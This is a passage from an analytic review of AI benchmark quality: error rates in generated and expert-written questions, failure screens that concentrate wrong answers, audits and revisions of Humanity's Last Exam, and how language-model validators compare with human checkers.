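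A flattened step skips a link in the chain. For example, the Nufenen Pass lies in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the question said that the pass itself bordered the Uri Alps. All 24 ambiguous descriptions had passed the automated check for ambiguity.

Lee and colleagues removed all 86 faulty questions before testing models. On the remaining 268, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 20.1%. If they had kept the faulty questions and the model had matched none of the reference answers to them, it would have scored 15.2%.

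### How often the annotators disagreed

The design called for two verdicts on every question, but the published agreement figures cover only 159 questions. The annotators agreed on 121 of these, or 76%. Two people who each rejected 22% of the questions at random would agree about 66% of the time, so the annotators agreed only modestly more often than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30. Lee and colleagues cite a guideline that labels with an alpha below 0.667 are too unreliable to use without further review.

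Of the 38 disagreements, 25 involved a possible invented relation or other factual error, 15 involved ambiguity, and seven of these involved both. Four involved stale data. Agreement was lowest in biochemistry, with an alpha of 0.10. Annotators had to decide, for instance, whether a compound was "naturally sourced" from a plant, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that specialists would help most in this area.

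They argue that alpha is low because most questions are sound, so a few borderline verdicts move it a lot. That is partly right, but 38 disputes in 159 questions is more than a few. The first author's rulings on them could change the error rate for the 159 questions by 24 percentage points. The first author recorded a reason for each decision but also had an interest in the benchmark. The overall error rate of 24% therefore depends heavily on how strict one person was.

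Generated questions can do much better in a human check. For *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), only 3,407 of 30,000 starting points passed the automated filters. Two annotators reviewed 2,000 of the results, agreed on 99% of the questions and found 98.5% of the questions and 99.3% of the answers sound. The strict filters probably helped, as did the task, since the annotators checked whether the supplied evidence supported an answer, which is easier to agree on than whether clues fit only one compound or company.

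### Three ways to divide 20 missed faults

An error rate also depends on what the researchers divide by. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) generates questions from annual reports, laws and patents to test search systems on repetitive documents. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, splits the documents into single facts and removes trivial or incomplete ones. The larger GPT-5 combines up to four facts into a question and writes ten versions. GPT-5 Nano then rejects versions that fail any of five criteria. For example, a question must not give away its answer, and it must require all the chosen facts but no others.

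Eight researchers checked 240 facts and 240 questions. The filter had accepted half of each and rejected the other half. Cho and Lee report that the filter missed 20 faults in 480 items, or 4.2%. But only an accepted item can contain a missed fault, so the rate should be calculated from the 240 accepted items, which makes it 8.3%.

| Missed faults as a share of | Facts | Questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
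| All items checked | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 12 of 240 (5.0%) | 20 of 480 (4.2%) |
| Accepted items | 8 of 120 (6.7%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 20 of 240 (8.3%) |
| Faulty items | 8 of 77 (10.4%) | 12 of 73 (16.4%) | 20 of 150 (13.3%) |

The share of accepted items that are faulty is the residual error rate, which matters to anyone using the questions. The share of faulty items that the filter accepts is the false-pass rate, which describes the filter. Faulty accepted items as a share of all items checked depend on how many rejected items the researchers chose to include. If they had checked nine rejected items for every accepted one, this share would have been about 0.8% for the same filter.

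The 10% figure for questions is a rough estimate. With a sample of 120, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%, and only one researcher judged most of the items. Cho and Lee also rank the accepted versions of each question and keep the best, so the finished questions may be better than this estimate suggests. The filter rejected 59 sound questions along with 61 faulty ones, but Cho and Lee reasonably prefer losing good questions to keeping bad ones.

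Mixed samples make other error rates hard to interpret too. *LG-Bench* (2026), a life-science benchmark, began with 13,250 generated questions, of which a committee of models filtered out 2,653. Experts checked 4,153 questions, some that the committee had flagged and some chosen at random from the rest, and rejected 397 (9.6%). That mixture doesn't represent the finished benchmark. The experts may have checked all 2,653 filtered-out questions and 1,500 others, since these add up to exactly 4,153. If so, the error rate among the 1,500 could be anything from 0% to 26%, depending on how many of the 397 rejected questions were among them.

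The error rate also depends on what counts as a fault. For *AgentHop* (2026), a set of questions about scientific papers, seven auditors reviewed 1,078 questions that had passed automated checks. They flagged 116, of which the team removed 35 and kept 81 with the flag attached. The error rate is 3.2% if only the removed questions count as faulty and 10.8% if all the flagged ones do.

Lee and colleagues report that 84% of DRBencher's questions are valid "excluding stale data", but they calculated this by counting the 30 questions with stale or wrong data as valid. Removing those questions leaves 268 valid questions out of 324, or 83%. The difference is larger in finance, where validity falls from 87.5% to 84%.

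### A model judge that found half the faults

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, which writes multiple-choice questions from a short description of the skill to be tested, without source documents. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes each question, its reasoning, the options and the answer, checking its work at each step. It then answers the question several times. If its most common answer differs from the reference answer, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses one.

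When the researchers checked 80 random questions by hand, three had a wrong reference answer and three had no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. A judge built on a different model, Qwen-Plus, flagged five of the 80. Only three of those five were among the six faulty questions, so the judge missed half of the faults and flagged two sound questions. Removing the five it flagged would have left three faulty questions among 75, an error rate of 4%.

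The judge was also less reliable on harder questions. Yuan and colleagues tested it on MATH, a set of human-written problems whose answers they assumed were all correct. It gave lower marks to the harder problems, apparently because it wrote longer analyses of them and made more mistakes. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction fixes only average scores and leaves individual verdicts unchanged.

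BenchMaker's measure of difficulty has the same weakness as a failure screen, because it counts how often GPT-4o mini disagrees with the reference answer. As the researchers added the self-checks, the tested models' error rate on the hardest mathematics questions fell from 62.8% to 51.5%. They suspect that wrong reference answers had made the questions look harder than they were. When they then steered the generator toward harder questions, the error rate rose to 76.8%. The corrected judge's score for soundness also fell from 1.02 to 0.93 (human-written problems score 1), so some of the added difficulty probably came from new faults.

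Yuan and colleagues argue that faulty questions don't affect confidence in a ranking if all models do equally well on them. If *K* is the share of faulty questions, then

true gap between two models = observed gap / (1 − *K*)

If two models score equally on the faulty questions, their ranking stays the same, but the observed gap between them shrinks. With 24% of questions faulty, as in DRBencher, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.6, so it would take more questions to distinguish the gap from chance. The assumption of equal scores fails if one model makes the same mistakes as the generator.

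### What "verified" can mean

Benchmark builders use the word "verified" for different checks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call all 544 LoHoSearch questions "human-verified", including those whose answers the annotators could not confirm as unique. Lee and colleagues call DRBencher's reference answers "programmatically verified", meaning that rerunning the code gives the same number.

Lee and colleagues also reran their difficulty filter with a different model, Llama 4 Maverick. The reference answers matched for all 89 questions that passed both filters, which they interpret as confirming that the answers don't depend on the filter. But both filters received the same questions with precomputed answers, so the answers could not have differed.

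A filter can also leave every item it keeps with the same label, even when the label is wrong for some of them. *Less Is More* (2026) describes AutoQA, a set of questions meant to require information from two manuals. GPT-4o removed the questions it classified as needing only one, so all 885 remaining questions are labeled as needing both. When a person checked 50 of them, only 23 needed both manuals, although the person applied a stricter standard than the filter. Ten of the 50 could not be answered.

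*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) avoids the problem by calling its automated verifier's output "derived annotations" rather than ground truth. Two authors then reviewed 690 items without seeing how models had answered them, and 462 were ready for use in the main experiments.

The loosest use of "verified" is in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), which introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions generated with Google's Gemini. Kazei marked 384 of them as verified because their source file gave a link for the answer, but he states that nobody had independently checked those answers. He marked the other 400, which are about events after the tested model's training data ended, as unverified.

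An error in an early version of the set shows why the answers need checking. One question was about the half-life of the muon, a short-lived particle, and the answer given was 2.197 microseconds, which Kazei had written from memory. That figure is the muon's mean lifetime, and the half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. A language model caught the mistake, and Kazei changed the question to ask for the mean lifetime.

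Later, an automated web search of the 400 unverified questions flagged 22 with a wrong answer or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. An earlier automated pass over all 784 questions, meant mainly to grade a model's answers, had flagged only three. The questions marked "unverified" have now been checked more closely than those marked "verified", though nobody has confirmed the 65 problems the later search flagged.

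At least one of the verified questions seems to be wrong. It asks which 1971 novel by Walker Percy won the National Book Award. The reference answer is *Love in the Ruins*, but Percy won that award in 1962, for *The Moviegoer*.

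## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions kept because models failed them

Contributors wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam and could submit one only if leading language models had failed to give the contributor's answer. People then chose the final 2,500 questions from the submissions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran the project with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed, and they competed for $500,000 in prizes.

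### A five-minute review

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how questions were tested against models. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a rationale. Several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, then tried to answer it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

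Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated these questions, and in a second round the organizers and reviewers picked the final set from the best-rated ones. The instructions asked for precise questions with a single, objectively correct answer. But reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take "more than 5 minutes".

The rule saved a great deal of work. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 questions takes about 1,100 hours, and checking a single graduate-level derivation or tracing one claim through the literature can take hours. But the rule also meant that, for many questions, only the contributor had verified the answer.

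If several strong models all give the same answer to a question and it differs from the question writer's, the writer may have made a mistake. The exam could have treated this agreement as a warning, but its rules made the question eligible for a prize.

After releasing the exam in January 2025, the organizers invited the public to report errors and questions whose answers were easy to find online. This "bug bounty" ran until March 21, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, and the organizers finalized the set at 2,500 questions on April 3, after replacing the items they had removed. Such a program catches an error only if someone with the right knowledge happens to read the question and reports the problem.

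### How 2% of wrong answers becomes 17%

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, and 20 of them (2%) have a wrong reference answer. The models miss 98 (10%) of the 980 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones. The failure screen keeps these 118 questions and discards the other 882, all of which are sound. This raises the share of questions with a wrong reference answer from 2% to 17% (20 of 118), even though nobody made any new mistakes.

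Better models make this worse, because they leave fewer sound questions in the set:

| Sound questions that the models miss | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* expresses the relationship as a formula. Write π for the share of faulty items among the candidates, *c* for the share of faulty items that survive the screen and *f* for the share of all items that survive. Then

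faulty share of the kept set = π*c* / *f*

In the example, that is 2% × 100% / 11.8%, or 17%. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts survived, so *f* was roughly 19% and the screen could have multiplied the faulty share by at most 5.4. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those attempts survived, about 16% of the 13,000 questions would have been faulty when they reached the reviewers. These estimates are rough because some contributors probably tried several versions of one question.

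In practice, *c* is below 100% because models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor or, on a multiple-choice question, pick an incorrect reference answer by chance. Finding out how much a screen raises the share of faulty questions therefore requires measurement.

### Sixty-one percent wrong labels among the hardest images

*Hard or Mislabeled?* used ImageNet, a large set of photographs each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, to measure how often the labels are wrong among images that models fail. People have relabeled the 50,000 validation images twice since the original release, so a researcher can apply any failure screen and count the wrong labels among the images it keeps. The study ran 103 public image classifiers and used 66 of them to work out how the label error rate changes as the screen gets stricter.

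| Rule for keeping an image | Share of images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

Each time the share of surviving images halved, the error rate among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The increase was about the same whether the screen got stricter by adding models or by giving each model more attempts. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark would want. Many of the others had correct labels but showed several objects.

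Even so, only about a fifth of the wrong labels remained after the strictest screen, which removed any image whose label at least one of the 66 classifiers matched. The share of faulty labels rose because the screen removed an even larger fraction of the correctly labeled images. ImageNet classifiers have many chances to match a wrong label because most of them learned from images that people had labeled in the same way. A model that must write out a number or name is much less likely to match a wrong answer by accident, so a larger share of the faulty questions should remain in a text benchmark.

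The study also examined a published benchmark, ImageNet-Hard. Its builders kept images that one model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, so the relabeling covers them. For 32% of these, none of the answers that the benchmark accepts is correct.

The corrections affected scores differently depending on the scoring rule. Lenient scoring accepted the original label and every category that people had found in the image, which raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepted only categories that were in the image and excluded images showing none of the 1,000 categories. This raised the same model's score from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former correct answers, which had matched labels for things that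 weren't in the image. The best score can therefore barely change after correction even when a third of the labels are wrong, if the model had matched enough of the wrong labels.

A careful human check after the screen can remove the extra wrong answers that the screen lets in. ImageNet-A also kept images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. When one annotator relabeled a sample without seeing any model's output, 10% of the labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could have done a similar check, but the five-minute rule limited how many wrong answers they could catch.

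### What FutureHouse found in chemistry and biology

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The bug bounty had ended months earlier without removing these answers. FutureHouse had noticed errors when it tried its agent on the exam's questions in these subjects. It then used its own AI tools and had specialists in both fields compare the answers and rationales with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also describes this mix of human and AI review.

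FutureHouse calls the 3.7 points a 95% confidence interval, which seems too narrow. An interval that narrow would normally require a random sample of about 580 questions, but the exam has only about 450 on chemistry, biology and medicine, including those with images. The figure matches one standard error for a sample of 150 questions. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 36%.

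One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that some chemists don't consider it noble because it is so reactive. Papers that list the amounts of noble gases on Earth leave it out. A model that answers radon, the rarest naturally occurring noble gas, gets no credit. The question looks written to trip up a model, and FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives for questions of this kind.

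The snakefly question is less clear-cut. It asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the reference answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this and cited a study of the stomach contents of related insects that found aphids and some pollen but no nectar. But the contributor's rationale refers to several papers that record nectar feeding, and FutureHouse acknowledged that such papers might exist. Its objection shows that the answer is hard to confirm, but the answer may still be right.

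A third question is how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit only to vials, which means the contents of an ampule should be used immediately. They traced the likely source of the error to a slide from a pharmacy board meeting. AI research tools often find the same slide and repeat the exam's answer, so the wrong reference answer gives points to models that make the same mistake as the contributor.

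FutureHouse had a reason to look for faults in the questions, since they lowered its agent's score. It also published a vetted subset of 149 chemistry and biology questions.

### Four rates and four rules

Phan and colleagues had also measured the problem. Before finalizing the exam, they had students at US universities solve a sample of questions in full, and the organizers, students and question authors discussed apparent errors until they agreed. From this they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. After FutureHouse published its audit, they added a review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of 18%, which would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

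| Rate | Who measured it | Questions | What counted against a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the answer |
| 25% | Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees |
| 18% | Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree, and one dissenter is not enough |
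| 15.4% | Phan and colleagues | The whole public set | A solver finds an error and the discussion upholds it |

Most of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from the reviewing rule. Phan and colleagues say their single-dissenter rule is close to FutureHouse's method, and the 25% it produced falls well inside the wider interval for FutureHouse's figure. The 15.4% covers different questions under a rule that took the author's view into account, so it does not correct either figure.

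The best rule depends on how often experts are wrong. A reviewer who misreads a sound question will flag it, and requiring more than one dissent filters out many such mistakes. But if only one reviewer knows the narrow topic, that person may be the only one to notice a real error, and the stricter rule discards the objection. Phan and colleagues describe their rates as normal for difficult expert-level benchmarks and add that doctors often disagree on complex health questions. The point about medicine is fair, but they had promised exam answers on which experts would not disagree.

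### 668 accepted, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues published the only attempt to recheck all 2,500 questions. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and rationale. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts then weighed all the evidence. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that both it and its answer were sound. If a question seemed repairable, two outside teams separately proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between these or combined them.

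They accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged, revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) as uncertain. Many of the revisions fixed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores, and others repaired notation, so it doesn't follow that three quarters of the exam was wrong. In computer science, formatting accounted for 95% of the faults in question wording.

Some of the corrections are easy to check. One reference answer placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, in the reticular formation. The revised answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. Another reference answer was a formula in algebraic geometry that failed when the reviewers worked out small cases by hand.

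Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at once, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't tell whether the answer was right for between two thirds and three quarters of these questions.

They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the changes. The last column here is calculated from their averages.

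| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
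| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

A question counts as revised here if it or its answer changed. Scores rose by 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the revised questions. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on revised questions suggests that about 26% of the text-only questions had changed in a way that could affect a score. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the original answer key had understated what they could do.

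### Could the new key lean toward the models?

The company that revised the answer key also makes some of the models scored against it, and it used models in the revision. In one of Zhai and colleagues' published prompts, a model is given the question, the reference answer, the rationale and earlier models' responses, and is asked for the correct answer. In another, a model chooses between the proposed repairs, and in a third, a model audits the result.

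This revision could favor models in two ways. First, experts recheck a reference answer when models persistently disagree with it, but nothing prompts them to recheck a wrong answer that models agree with. The revision is therefore more likely to remove errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them. Second, an expert who is unsure may accept a fluent derivation from a model, especially if several models reach the same result.

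One of the revisions shows how this could happen. The question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a smaller "draft" model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. It asks what share of proposals the main model should be expected to accept if the same model is used for both roles. The contributor answered that it would be slightly less than 1, because the graphics chip performs the two calculations differently and introduces rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, as textbook theory predicts. But the contributor had described the question as a sanity check, and someone checking a real system might well see a number just below 1. Keeping only questions that models fail favors those whose intended answer departs from the textbook. If revisers change such answers back to the textbook ones, models will score higher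 whether or not the contributor was right.

The table also shows that every model did better on the revised questions than on the unchanged ones, with the gap especially large for Grok 4.1 Fast (43% against 24%). This would happen if the revisers had adopted the models' own answers. It could also result from the failure screen, because a wrong reference answer lets an easy question into the exam, and correcting the answer makes the question easy again. The unchanged questions also seem to include the uncertain ones, and any faults in those would lower scores. The averages alone can't distinguish these explanations.

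Zhai and colleagues also point out that models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after the revision. For GPT-5.2, calibration error, a measure of the mismatch, fell from 45 to 36. This is weak evidence that the new answers are correct, because calibration would also improve if the revisers had replaced the original answers with ones the models were confident in.

The protocol has several safeguards. Zhai and colleagues treat agreement among models as a reason to investigate, never as proof. People made the final decisions, and reviewers with doctorates examined contentious cases. The prompts tell the models to return nothing if they are unsure, and questions that the experts could not resolve went into the uncertain set. There is no sign that Qwen benefited, since its gain of 8.2 points was below average. However, its original scores are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5,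 so one model's pair of scores may be a copying error.

The bias would also have to be very large to reverse the conclusion. Suppose the experts had adopted a false model answer for one in ten revised questions, and every model gave that answer. Overall scores would be 2.6 points too high, while the gains were about 8 to 12 points. To explain the whole gain, the experts would have had to replace correct answers with false ones in about a third of the revised questions. The concern is based on how the protocol works, and nobody has shown that the protocol distorted the results. Specialists could help settle the matter by choosing between the old and new answers for a random sample of revised questions, without knowing which was which or what any model had said.

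### Physicists review the questions that a model kept failing

The closest thing to an independent check covers physics, where Zhai and colleagues left most of the disputed answers unresolved. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) brought together physics professors and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale University, and gave each one questions from their own subfield. The team included staff from a trading firm but nobody from an AI developer.

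They began with 202 text-only physics questions from the exam. To save effort, they audited only those that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had missed on every attempt. For each, the auditor read the question, the reference answer and the model's response. If the question or the reference answer was flawed, the team dropped the question rather than repairing it. The final set had 116 questions.

| Model | 202 original questions | 116 remaining questions |
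|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% |

Almost all of this rise comes from the smaller number of questions. GPT-5.6-Sol matched the answer key on an average of about 96 of the 202 questions and about 91 of the 116 that remained. The higher score is only as reliable as the decisions to drop questions, as was also true when Haas and colleagues removed questions from SimpleQA. If the auditors were right about all 86 dropped questions, 43% of the exam's text-only physics questions were unusable.

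Two features of the design could have made the corrected score too high. The auditors could see the model's reasoning, so they might have accepted a persuasive but mistaken derivation. They also left alone every question that GPT-5.6-Sol had got right at least once, so any wrong reference answers it matched are still in the set and still earn it points. This selection favours GPT-5.6-Sol, which lost about four matching answers when the team removed the questions, while Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost about seven.

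The same team's work on other physics benchmarks suggests the auditors were mostly right. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written problems in condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 faulty problems instead of dropping them and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Since the number of problems hardly changed, the rise came from the corrections. Adding a missing assumption can make a problem easier, though Ansari and colleagues say they avoided simplifying the physics.

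The physicists' results also show that keeping text questions because a model fails them can concentrate faulty ones. They looked for faulty questions using persistent failure, which the exam's organizers had used to find good ones. In a set of 100 undergraduate questions from the UGPhysics benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol missed 22 on every attempt. The auditors blamed the question or its reference answer in 18 of those cases, the automated grader in three and the model in one. Keeping only those 22 questions would have produced a benchmark that was 82% faulty from a set with known faults in 18% of its questions.

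### Which exam a score refers to

A score on Humanity's Last Exam is now hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. In Zhai and colleagues' February 2026 comparison, the best result with the original answer key was 40.4%, from Gemini 3 Pro on the text-only questions. Artificial Analysis recorded 68% in October 2026, but on its own refined set. Some of the difference is due to better models and some to better questions, but the two effects can't be separated using these scores because they come from different models on different sets.

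## What language-model checks and human checks each catch

The revision of Humanity's Last Exam combined model and specialist checks, so its results don't show which errors each caught. A direct comparison needs items that many people have judged separately. Some grammar tests have such judgments, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) uses them to compare three language models with human judges.

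### Labels that people reject

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. The benchmark labels one of them acceptable, and a language model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. But native speakers don't always agree with that label.

Tang and Qu examined 348 sentence pairs from BLiMP, an English benchmark, each judged by about 20 people. In 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half of the judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable. They call this class "label not supported". Such a label isn't necessarily wrong, since speakers of different dialects may disagree. In one such pair, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from", which the benchmark labels acceptable, and "James is apt to flee from".

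The three models also judged which sentence in each pair was more natural. Tang and Qu compared the models with randomly chosen panels of the human judges, and scored both against the remaining judges.

| Who checked | Agreed with the majority of the remaining judges | Unsupported labels caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
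| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |

All three models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught less than half as many unsupported labels as one person. A validator that always accepted the benchmark's label would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of pairs and catch no unsupported labels, so 94% agreement is not evidence that a validator can find them.

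The set had only 19 unsupported labels, so the models' 9% to 20% means they caught two to four pairs. The gap between model and human checks was much smaller on a larger set in Quebec French, where 112 of 1,693 labels lacked support. The models caught 38% to 46% of those 112, and one person caught 50%.

Prompting can make a validator flag more labels. When the models rated each sentence separately on a scale of 1 to 5, they caught 38% to 52% of the unsupported labels in BLiMP. But across the two sets, they also flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs where at least three quarters of the judges supported the label.

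### Deleting the pairs that models get wrong

These false alarms fall more often on pairs that other models get wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten open models of up to 9 billion parameters on both sets, using only pairs whose label most people supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting every pair Gemini had flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random.

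Part of this rise is legitimate, because some of the deleted pairs had labels that people reject. On the Quebec French set, however, people rejected the labels of only 85 of the 426 deleted pairs, and the filter kept 27 other pairs whose labels they rejected. All ten models scored higher on the set left by this filter than on a version filtered by the human judgments, by 3.4 points on average. On BLiMP, where the filter deleted only 31 pairs, the average score was the same on both versions.

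People also tend to flag pairs that models find hard. Supported pairs that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models than the rest, and those that a majority of three people flagged were 21.7 points harder. The gap for Gemini's ratings was between these two figures. The validators that chose between the two sentences had larger gaps, of 27 to 32 points.

For one pair of French sentences, 11 of 12 judges preferred the version with *copinages* to the version with the English loanword *plugs*. Six of the seven validators (three models with two prompts each, plus a panel) flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text, though their data show only that the preferences coincide. In a repeat on Dutch sentences, with the method fixed in advance,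 the gap was 13.4 points and the extra rise in accuracy was 1.6 points.

### How far the result applies to obscure facts

A native speaker can reliably judge by intuition whether a sentence sounds natural, but checking when a Colombian town was founded requires a good source. Someone who can't find one may catch nothing, so the 47% that one person caught is weak evidence of how well people check obscure facts.

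The arithmetic of agreement applies to any benchmark in which most items are sound, and the effect of filtering probably does too. A validator that relies on memory rejects questions whose reference answers conflict with its recalled answer, and models with similar training are likely to miss the same questions. Deleting those questions raises the models' scores even if the reference answers were right. A failure screen, which keeps only questions that models answered incorrectly, lowers scores.

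*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) describes a check that could make a factual test easier. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, scored each answer option from 0 to 10 for correctness. A question was kept only if the reference answer scored at least two points higher than every other option, so a question could be removed because gpt-5-mini didn't know the answer. A separate relevance filter removed very few questions, since 190 of the 200 it scored got full marks.

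Reading tests offer some indirect evidence. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two such tests and used other model calls to filter out questions that broke the rules. One author judged that 73% of the generated questions about negation and 89% of those about quantities were valid. The new versions were easier for models than the human-written ones, but the generated questions may have been simpler even before filtering. The tests also supplied passages containing the answers, so the result may not apply to questions about obscure facts. To test the effect on those, researchers would need a set in which people had established the true answer to every question, including those the validator accepted.

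### Agreeable validators

A validator is agreeable if it accepts almost everything, right or wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency using 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote comments to help the students fix their programs, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Experts had labeled the comments from six of the models.

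Most validators accepted at least 96% of the valid comments but rejected at most 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The table shows how a validator that accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones would perform on three mixtures of valid and invalid outputs.

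| Invalid outputs | Validator's accuracy | Valid outputs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 91% | 92.5% | 94% |
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 86% |
| 95% | 29% | 5% | 76% |

On the first mixture, where most answers are correct, the validator judges nine out of ten answers correctly, and its pass rate is only two points above the true accuracy. On very hard questions, where only 5% of a model's answers are correct, the same validator would pass 76% of them. UQ's validator was much stricter, but a builder who tested a validator only on mostly correct answers could easily miss that it was too lenient for hard questions.

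Voting helped only a little. A majority of the 14 validators rejected 19% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues did better with a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four validators vote against it. It rejected 31% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But the validators unanimously accepted 26% of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could catch those.

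Some model checks instead reject too many sound items. Nearly half of the items that Cho and Lee's filters rejected were sound. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of models caught 97% of the errors that the paper's author had marked in 500 passages, but more than a third of the passages it flagged were fine. Both checks make sense as a first pass before human review, but without that review they discard a lot of good material.

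### Errors among the images nobody flagged

The opposite problem, errors that a first pass never flags, existed well before language models became validators. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. In the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, an algorithm flagged 5,440 whose labels conflicted with an image classifier's predictions. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged image, and in 2,916 cases fewer than three of them supported the label. The resulting error rate of about 6% is based on counting the other 44,560 labels as correct.

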